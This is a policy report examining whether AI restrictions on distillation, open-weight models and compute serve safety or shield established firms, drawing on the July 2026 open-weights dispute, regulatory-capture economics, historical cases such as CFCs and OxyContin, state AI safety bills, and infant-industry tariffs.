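# Telling Safety Rules from Protection of Established Firms in AI Policy

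## The dispute over AI restrictions

Governments and AI companies have proposed, and in some cases adopted, limits on training one AI model on the outputs of another, on releasing models for anyone to download, and on selling computing power for AI. Supporters describe these limits as safety or national-security measures, while critics say they shield the leading companies from competition. A single rule can do both. The dispute became public in the United States in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free, downloadable model that came close to the best American systems, and some US officials considered stopping American businesses from using such Chinese models.

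### Distillation, open weights and compute

In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong AI model many questions and trains a second model to imitate its answers, which takes far less computing than building the ability from scratch. Companies restrict distillation through their terms of service and by closing accounts, but according to PPC Land, Anthropic has admitted that it often spots the accounts only after much of the copying has happened. US officials have also threatened sanctions. Most of the dispute concerns *industrial-scale distillation*, in which a developer collects very large volumes of outputs in violation of the model provider's terms.

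A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions or trillions of them, that are learned during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*, but outsiders can use a *closed model* only through a service run by its developer or a cloud company. A restriction might bar businesses from using certain open-weight models, make the companies that host them liable for security breaches, or require developers to pass safety tests before publishing them.

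*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. The usual restriction on compute is an *export control*, a legal requirement to obtain a licence before supplying goods, software or technology to foreigners. The United States already applies such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China.

### The July 2026 exchange

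On 20 July 2026, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* that parts of the administration had previously tried to keep Chinese open-weight models out of American companies, and that Kimi K3 had revived the effort. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials worried about harming innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left. According to New York Times reporting that The Decoder summarised in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the options in 2026 included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US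 cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

Opponents of a ban answered on 24 July with an open letter, which Microsoft hosts under the title *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights let smaller organisations build on advanced models without paying top prices, keep competition alive and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot recall published weights and modified copies are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition because they thought attackers would use advanced AI anyway and defenders would need models of similar strength. They also asked officials to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction from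 closed models, which they wanted to handle through targeted law and contracts.

Published counts of the signatories differ because companies kept joining. Tom's Hardware counted 25 at the launch on 24 July in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), none of which sold access to a closed frontier model. A day later, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported 32, including OpenAI, in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). PPC Land, writing after Anthropic's reply of 27 July, reported 77. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August. Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August, and Anthropic was not among them.

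Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. The greater danger is that an authoritarian government builds stronger models than the United States has and uses them for military superiority or repression, which it could do without publishing anything. The lesser is that someone misuses a capable model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, which legitimate American businesses are unlikely to do. Amodei granted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been the goal.

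In place of a ban, Amodei made three proposals:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation, which in Amodei's view lets Chinese labs come within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips.
- Require safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, whatever its country of origin. Amodei thought that this would work only if China took part.

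The letter and the reply disagree less than the quarrel around them suggested. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He also endorsed the letter's remedy for distillation, but put more emphasis on the crackdown than on the technique's ordinary uses. The clearest disagreement is over a factual question, whether open models help defenders. The signatories hold that they do, while Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, judged that only the ban was indefensible and that Anthropic and the rest of the industry were not far apart.

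No ban followed. In August the administration finalized a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. According to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), the text expressly leaves open models unrestricted once their developers have released them. In mid-November, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) reported that officials had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models but had stopped short of new restrictions or punishment. They were considering a milder step, requiring companies such as Airbnb to state publicly that they use Chinese models. Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report calling for stronger measures, including penalties for illicit extraction. The committees noted that one Chinese developer,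 Zhipu, was already on the Entity List.

### Who gains from what

An *incumbent* is a firm or country that already leads a market. The July dispute involved several incumbents that lead different markets. Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that a company's source of revenue helps predict its view of open weights, and this is true of most of the parties to the dispute.

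Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money by selling access to closed models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Free models of similar quality push their prices down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI from outside government, called the two a "duopoly" in model revenue and accused them of wanting the government to remove their open-source competition. This is an accusation of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulated industry steers rules or regulators towards its own benefit. Amodei's concession about a ban also applies, at least in part, to the three proposals. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, which are accused of copying its models. The testing proposal is less one-sided because it would bind Anthropic too.

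Nvidia sells chips, so it gains buyers when more people run AI models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the public campaign for the letter. Huang has said that one in four tokens (the units of text that models process) already comes from an open model. Tom's Hardware pointed out that many of the organisations running such models, unlike Google and Amazon, have no chips of their own design to use instead. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, added that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, which makes customers for open models more valuable to Nvidia. Amodei's chip proposal would also reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

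Microsoft, which according to Willison shepherded the letter, rents out computing power on which customers run all kinds of models, as do Amazon and Google. The proposed ban on dealings with Chinese developers would have directly affected cloud companies. Meta, Mistral and Reflection, which signed on the first day, publish weights themselves and had their own products to defend. Other signatories are customers for AI models. DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Kimi, and an executive at Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices.

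OpenAI fits the pattern worst. In the days before the letter, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Semafor reported in *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Ball later denied calling for the government to discourage Chinese AI. OpenAI then signed the letter. Signing did not strictly contradict its warnings, since its spokesperson had already told Axios that Chinese progress was no argument against openness and had asked for a national framework to evaluate models. Forlini suggested that OpenAI may also have had a business reason to sign, fearing a government that decides which models companies can sell. In June the administration had in effect forced two of Anthropic's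 models off the market. Google, which also sells mostly closed models, signed the letter too.

Established firms do not act as a group, because a rule that protects the leading seller of AI models may cost the leading seller of chips a lot. Even two companies in the same business can disagree about whether low-priced competitors or regulators are the more immediate threat.

The governments have interests too. American officials are responsible for security and also want American companies to win, and the House committees pursue both aims in their joint report. They warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. They also find that the United States has no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is about building one. The administration was split, with Sacks championing open weights while Treasury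 Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

Beijing gains when Chinese models spread. The House committees, which are not a neutral source, quote a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The Chinese Embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposes politicising trade and technology. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who attribute the American proposals to fear of losing a technological monopoly. Fortune (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping and Huang were by then using much the same language about openness. Beijing's commitment to openness may have limits, since the House committees also cite reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

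### Three questions in one argument

A *safety rationale* is the claim that a rule reduces a specific harm to people other than the firms it shields. This includes national-security claims, which are labeled as such. *Protectionism* means using a rule to shield some producers from competitors, at home or abroad. Under these definitions, some of the July arguments fall into categories that the speakers did not use. Bessent complained that Chinese developers steal American intellectual property. The victims of that theft are the American labs that a crackdown would shield, so his complaint may be a good reason for a law, but it is not a safety rationale. Amodei argued that distillation helps an authoritarian state catch up in a technology with military uses, which is a safety rationale of the national-security kind.

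Sorting the arguments does not show which of them motivated anyone. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power. The newspaper is itself suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. Forlini doubted the high-minded language on every side, and Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suspected the participants of deliberately keeping the discussion shallow. There is little direct evidence of motive. An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months, but Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought such a ban. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, which does not contradict Amodei, who openly supports chip controls.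 People also have more than one motive and may not know which one matters most to them.

Even if a company admitted that it backed a rule for profit, that would not settle whether the rule improves safety. A sprinkler manufacturer might lobby for a law requiring sprinklers in hotels only to increase its sales, and the law could still save lives. A sincere campaigner can also back a rule that prevents no harm and drives small hotels out of business. Similarly, Nvidia's profits from open models are no evidence against its claim that defenders need them.

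The public debate mixes three separate questions: why someone proposed a rule, how the rule affects the harm it is meant to reduce, and how it affects competition. Sacks inferred the labs' motive from what they stood to gain, and Amodei's reply was also about motive. Neither argument helps determine whether a rule such as mandatory testing would prevent an attack.

There is little dispute that the proposed ban on business use of Chinese models would help American labs compete, since Amodei and Sacks both think so. Whether it would reduce harm depends on the harm. Amodei is probably right that a ban on legitimate companies would not stop an attacker who can download the same weights. The House committees, however, worry mainly about the companies themselves, which might build a model with hidden faults into their customer service or software, and a ban would reduce that risk. Outsiders have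 no good way to tell whether officials considered the ban to protect American firms from competition, as Rostoum thought, or because of stolen technology and security, the reasons the officials gave.

The next sections explain how established firms profit from safety rules. They then cover infant-industry tariffs, old bans on exporting technology, countries that caught up by copying, and the methods courts and trade tribunals use to detect disguised protection. The report draws seven tests from this historical and legal record, and the last sections apply them to distillation, open weights and compute.

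## How safety rules can profit established firms

Economists have studied regulatory capture, the charge that Sacks made against Anthropic and OpenAI, for more than fifty years. Much of the modern argument goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist. Stigler started from the fact that only the state can compel people. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, fix prices or suppress substitutes, such as margarine in the case of butter producers. He expected any industry with enough political strength to seek control over entry, and usually to prefer it to subsidies, because a subsidy would soon attract new firms to share it. As a rule, he argued, an industry's regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

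Stigler's main statistical test examined weight limits on trucks, which every US state had by the early 1930s. The limits protected the roads, but also the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Sometimes the railroads' influence was obvious. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks threatened the railroads less), and where a larger share of highways had good surfaces. The first two results fit a contest between interest groups. The third would also result if highway departments were simply protecting the roads, although Stigler noted that states might have built good roads because trucks were useful there. For four-wheel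 trucks, road quality was about as strong a predictor as truck ownership by farmers. For six-wheel trucks, the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to rely on, though Stigler called all three factors significant.

Stigler's conclusion went further than this evidence supports. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses, and Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The article also contains evidence that politics can favor small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, which the government justified on national defense grounds, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8 percent.

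Stigler had little to say about people who support a rule because they believe in it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in Washington, included them in his account in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. Laws in some American states closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. Yandle argued that many lasting rules have both kinds of supporter, who need not meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers have a steady financial interest in keeping the law.

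Members of a coalition behind a safety rule may agree on a goal, while those seeking profit care mostly about the method. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes an example. Power plants could cut sulfur pollution cheaply by burning low-sulfur coal from the American West. Eastern coal interests and some environmentalists backed a rule that in practice made new plants install scrubbers, machines that clean the exhaust, whichever coal they burned. Eastern mines kept their customers, and the country paid more than necessary for cleaner air.

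### When a costly rule pays

A rule usually costs the established firm something too, so why the firm would want it needs explaining. The standard explanation, from Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), is that a firm can gain from a rule or practice that burdens its competitors more than itself. The paper compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs need not lose money first, and it can gain even if the rivals stay in business, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price goes up. A compulsory product standard can exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

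Their model has one large firm and many small ones that take the market price as given. A rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms cut back, and the price rises. If the large firm goes on selling the same quantity, it earns the price rise on every unit and pays its own added cost. It therefore gains when

Δp × q > ΔC

where Δp is the rise in price, q is the firm's output and ΔC is its added cost. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the firm can usually do better still by adjusting its output.

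The size of the price rise depends on the market. In the same model it is

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, σ is the large firm's market share, ε is the sensitivity of buyers to price and εₛ is the sensitivity of the small firms' supply to price. Both sensitivities are elasticities, the percentage change in quantity that follows a one percent change in price. Suppose the large firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by 50 cents, and the large firm gains if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost. If buyers are twice as sensitive, the price rises by only 33 cents.

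Three years later, Salop and Scheffman (1986) showed in *Cost-Raising Strategies* that the wider effects are hard to predict. Small firms sometimes also profit from the higher price. If the large firm has market power, the price can even fall. Total welfare can rise when production moves from higher-cost producers to a lower-cost one. Counting the harm that a safety rule prevents would add a term to total welfare, but it would not change the condition under which the large firm profits.

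### A fixed cost and two developers

Many safety duties, such as an annual audit, cost about the same whatever the size of the firm. Because such a duty does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, prices need not rise at first. They rise when some firms leave the market or decide not to enter.

In this invented example, a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on testing, documentation and outside review. Developers sell access to their models at $5 a unit, and each unit costs $3 to supply. A large developer has other fixed costs of $1.5 billion a year, and a small one has $30 million.

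| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold per year | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Profit before the law | $500 million | $10 million |
| Cost of compliance per unit | 2 cents | $1 |
| Profit after the law, price unchanged | $480 million | loss of $10 million |
| Profit if the small developer leaves and the price rises 5 cents | $530 million | none |

The large developer profits from the rule if the price rises by more than 2 cents, or 0.4 percent. With a 5-cent increase, it takes in an extra $50 million and keeps $30 million after paying $20 million for compliance, not counting any customers it gains from the firm that left.

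Small changes to the law reverse the result. If the law exempts small developers, nobody leaves, the price stays the same and the large developer is $20 million worse off. The same happens if buyers can switch to a foreign or free model that the law does not cover. A developer hoping to profit should therefore want a rule with few exemptions. So should someone who sincerely fears a dangerous model, because exemptions leave the danger in place. Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model, whatever its origin, is a rule of this kind, so readers cannot infer the motive from its form alone.

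The large developer gains $30 million whether or not the testing improves safety. If the testing lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, it is worth $100 million a year, and the public is better off even though customers pay about $50 million more and a competitor has left the market. If the testing catches nothing, the public is worse off.

Real AI markets resemble the example in one important respect. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that a leading model costs a great deal to train and very little to run for one more user, which already pushes the market towards a few large sellers. They warned competition authorities to watch for strategic lobbying. But they also thought that a concentrated market might be safer in some ways, since developers under less competitive pressure may release products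 less hastily. (Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon.)

Lawmakers often try to spare small firms by applying a rule only above a threshold, such as an amount of computing power. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball (2025) objected that as the frontier advances, a threshold that covers only the leaders today will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Regularly updating the threshold would ease that problem, but Ball doubted that rules should target individual models and preferred rules for whole companies.

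### Measured effects

The classic attempt to measure such gains is Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick's *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982). They studied the strict limits that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set in 1978 on cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung, in textile workers. Using an event study, they found that textile companies' shares rose around the regulator's decisions by more than movements in the whole market would predict, which suggests that investors expected the rule to raise profits. They found a similar gain for owners of existing metal smelters after a 1973 court decision that made it harder to build new plants in places with clean air.

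The smelter result is easier to believe than the cotton result, because the smelter decision clearly obstructed newcomers. John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks (1986) reexamined the cotton-dust rules using a wider set of dates and did not find the general gain. The textile industry's trade association also fought the standard up to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 1981. Either most of the industry misjudged its interests, or only some firms, probably those with modern mills, stood to gain. The health benefit was large in any case. OSHA later estimated that the disease affected about a fifth of cotton workers in 1978 and about one percent in 2000, although new machinery and the decline of the American industry must account for some of the drop.

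Better data exist for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook increased their relative shares. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

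Compliance costs probably explain only part of this. A website that fears a fine has reason to keep the suppliers it trusts to obey the law, and those tend to be well-known firms. The drop in the number of suppliers was also partly the law's aim, since each supplier was another company collecting visitors' data.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. Their estimates leave out the value of the privacy that users gained.

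The same trade-off appears in other fields. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, one of Stigler's successors at Chicago, came to a milder position than Stigler's. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman accepted that such rules may be worth having on balance.

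### Three sellers and their own dangerous products

Companies sometimes support restrictions on products they invented and sold for years. Three such cases are old enough for the safety claims to be compared with the results.

While a pesticide is under patent, its inventor has a strong reason to defend it to regulators. After the patent expires, cheap copies take the sales, and the inventor may earn more if farmers switch to a newer product that is still patented. The inventor also knows the most about the old product's risks, because regulators rely largely on studies that manufacturers supply. In *For Safety or Profit?* (2020), the political scientist Rebecca Perlman drew on evidence from the regulation of agricultural chemicals to argue that companies use this knowledge selectively. They reveal dangers, or stop defending a product, when stricter rules would hurt their competitors more.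 On this account, the information may be true even though the company times its release to suit its own interests.

The weedkiller metolachlor illustrates the pattern. It is a mixture of mirror-image molecules, only some of which provide most of the weed-killing effect. As the patent ran out, its Swiss manufacturer introduced a purified version that farmers could apply at a rate about a third lower, and the US Environmental Protection Agency registered it in 1997 as a reduced-risk product. The company then gave up its own registrations for the old mixture. The change suited the company, and it also had the benefit of putting less chemical on fields. Generic manufacturers still obtained registrations for the old mixture a few years later, so the regulator's support for the better product did not give its maker a monopoly.

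**CFCs.** Chlorofluorocarbons are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted further controls for about a decade, arguing that the science was unsettled. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits, and in 1988, after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses, it promised to stop making CFCs.

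James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argued that DuPont's decision to support restrictions on CFCs made commercial sense. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. The substitutes cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies could develop them. The historian Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubted that DuPont had a lead in substitutes that could explain its decision. DuPont's motive is still disputed, but the phase-out worked whether or not the company profited. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments ended nearly all CFC production. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

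Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin released a strong opioid slowly, but people who crushed the tablets could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the tablet with one that was hard to crush. US law allows generic copies of a discontinued drug only if the maker did not withdraw it for reasons of safety or effectiveness. On 16 April 2013, the day the patent on the original tablet was due to expire, the Food and Drug Administration ruled that Purdue had withdrawn it for safety reasons and refused to accept generic versions of it. The ruling, which Purdue had requested, kept cheap copies of its former product off the market.

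The safety claim was partly true. Theodore Cicero and colleagues (2012) surveyed more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid addiction. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 percent before the change to 12.8 percent 21 months later. But many who gave it up moved to other opioids, most often heroin.

Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) measured the shift by comparing states where misuse of OxyContin had been common before 2010 with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths rose much faster in the first group, and the three economists attributed as much as 80 percent of the threefold national increase in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new tablet. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) concluded that for each prescription-opioid death the new tablet prevented, roughly one person died from heroin. In 2020 the FDA's outside advisers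 agreed that the tablet had reduced snorting and injecting, but few of them thought it had reduced overdoses.

These studies test the 2010 tablet change, not the FDA's 2013 refusal of generics. By 2013 many users had already moved to heroin, and cheap crushable generics might have drawn in new users. The refusal may have been right even if the new tablet did more harm than good at first. The FDA asked whether people abused one product less, but whether fewer people died was more important.

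Companies profited in all three cases, and the results ranged from protecting the ozone layer to a shift from pills to heroin. Someone judging these rules by who profited would have rejected the CFC treaty, while the narrow safety claim alone would have led them to overrate the new OxyContin. In trade disputes, tribunals often ask whether a less restrictive rule would have achieved the same goal, and a later section describes how they decide.

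### Safety as an argument against rules

Established firms can also use talk of safety to avoid regulation. DuPont did something like this before 1986, when it answered calls for controls by asking for more research. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a similar tactic among AI companies. A developer publishes its own safety framework, usually a promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The company presents the tests as rigorous enough for the public to trust the framework, but says the science of testing is too immature to base laws on. Governments then work on improving the tests, while the promises remain voluntary.

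Yew and Judge take their examples from the companies' own statements. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risk was "nascent", and Anthropic's Amodei used the same point in 2024 to argue against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" in California. Companies that publish open models have asked for open-source exemptions. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software outside its AI Act, and the final law includes a partial exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought open-source exceptions in the California bill. Yew and Judge argue that an accurate statement about the science can also be a convenient reason to delay regulation. They do not say that the tests are useless or the arguments insincere, and the science of evaluating AI really was young in 2023.

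A safety law can even reduce a company's costs. In April 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois on liability for AI catastrophes (Munis, 2026). Under the bill OpenAI supported, a developer would escape liability for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). The reports might do some good, but companies have a reason to be careful when they expect to be sued for carelessness. The bill would have weakened that reason in return for reports that large developers mostly produce already.

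Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The interviewees mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals at the expense of others, and worried less about rules that crush competitors. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which topics officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The study recorded opinions, and 17 interviews cannot show how often capture occurs. The interviews also predate the state frontier-safety laws that companies now argue over.

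### AI companies and the state bills

By the summer of 2026 California, New York and Illinois had such laws, and the leading developers disagreed about going further. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill in July. Anthropic's version required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, and it allowed the state attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI's version had none of these provisions.

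On 24 July the Massachusetts Senate passed a text closer to Anthropic's, as part of an economic development bill. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that the text requires outside reviews of the leading labs' most advanced models at least every 120 days. Reviewers would check whether the models could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop development. Illinois requires one audit a year, mainly to check that a company follows its own safety guidelines. OpenAI's head of state policy compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart. Google also opposed the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

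Each company has reasons that go beyond its own interest. OpenAI argued that frequent reviews would delay the cybersecurity models that defenders need. It also wants states to copy one another's laws until a national standard exists. In OpenAI's public statement of that position, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) adds that a patchwork of laws diverts resources, especially at start-ups and small companies. That argument has limited force against the Massachusetts text, which covers only the leading labs, but it would be stronger if, as Ball warned, the text later covered smaller firms. A uniform standard modeled on the Illinois law would also save OpenAI money, since the company has to meet that standard anyway.

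Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Its position has moved since 2024, when Amodei warned against prescriptive law. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. By its own account, Anthropic already gives METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. If so, regular outside review might cost Anthropic less than it costs its competitors. That difference is one condition in the theory of raising rivals' costs. Another is a rise in price, which is hard to see here. The review is cheap next to the budgets of OpenAI and Google, so neither would leave the market because of it. Delay is a more plausible burden, because a lab that has to wait for reviewers may lose customers to one that does not. Whether Anthropic would wait less than its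 rivals depends on details that nobody has yet tested.

Anthropic also worked to win public support by paying for a poll of 1,264 registered voters. The results, in MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), were scheduled for release four days before the Senate vote. Beale (2026) reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that the company's staff donated to candidates and committees while lawmakers were weighing the rules. The poll and the donations show that the company and its staff wanted to influence the outcome, but a company would have behaved the same way whether it believed in the bill or expected to profit from it.

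*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, because large companies are better organized than the public that bears the cost. In Massachusetts, the incumbents wanted different laws, and the stricter one would burden the incumbents themselves, whereas critics of AI regulation would expect large companies to agree on rules that shut out everyone else. Companies could still capture the drafting, for instance through the choice of reviewers, but the law would then favor one large company's preferences over another's.

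The bill has not become law. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the House version, which passed 148 to 2, has no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the texts since 30 July. If they do not agree by the time the session ends on 5 January 2027, the bill lapses.

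## Infant-industry tariffs

An *infant industry* is a new industry that cannot yet match foreign costs but might do so after a period of protection. Supporters of a tariff for such an industry can openly ask for protection and argue that the country will be better off for having paid for it. The companies arguing over state AI bills, by contrast, present their proposals as safety measures, whatever they stand to gain. The infant-industry argument is the most respectable economic defense of protectionism, so a company whose safety rationale fails might be tempted to fall back on it.

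Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, gave an early version of the infant-industry argument in his *Report on Manufactures* (1791). American workshops faced foreign rivals that already had skilled workers, regular customers and often government support. Hamilton asked Congress for tariffs, but for many goods he preferred subsidies, which do not raise prices for buyers. He also doubted that a government should keep subsidizing long-established industries.

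Friedrich List, a German economist, developed the infant-industry argument in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841). He thought free trade suited nations at a similar level of development, but that free trade between a manufacturing power and a nation just starting to industrialize would keep the weaker one from ever building industry. As a rough cutoff, he concluded that a country lacked the conditions for an industry that could not start behind a duty of 40 to 60 percent, or carry on later behind one of 20 to 30 percent.

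The argument depends on how producers learn. Much of the skill in a factory is unwritten practical knowledge that workers learn only by doing the job. An established producer already has this knowledge, and its low prices may stop a newcomer from ever gaining it. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a post on an economic history blog, adds that firms in the same place learn from one another as workers change jobs and competitors copy ideas, so a larger industry can have lower costs than a small one.

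### Two conditions and a formula

John Stuart Mill, who otherwise supported free trade, accepted the argument for infant-industry tariffs in 1848, provided the industry would eventually survive without protection. He wrote that one country's advantage might come only from having started sooner. He allowed a temporary duty for an industry "perfectly suitable to the circumstances of the country", because no private person would accept a sure loss while the workers learned.

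The Irish economist Charles Bastable later pointed out that survival is not enough, since a country can pay more for an industry than the industry is ever worth. Bastable's condition is that the later gains, discounted to the present, must exceed the costs that the country bears in the meantime:

Σ Bₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ > Σ Cₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

where Cₜ is the cost of protection in year t, Bₜ is the gain in year t from having the industry, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later dollar counts for less than a present one.

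Suppose a country uses 10 million units of a product a year and can import them at $10 each. Its own factories start with a cost of $14 a unit, and a tariff makes buyers pay the factories' cost. That cost falls by $1 a year until it reaches $9 and stays there. The country loses $40 million in the first year, $30 million in the second, $20 million in the third and $10 million in the fourth. It breaks even in the fifth year and gains $10 million a year from the sixth. The table shows how these results change when one assumption changes at a time.

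| | Discounted costs | Discounted gains | Passes Bastable's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls $1 a year, discount rate 5 percent | $95 million | $165 million | Yes |
| Same, discount rate 10 percent | $91 million | $68 million | No |
| Cost falls 50 cents a year, discount rate 5 percent | $161 million | $132 million | No |
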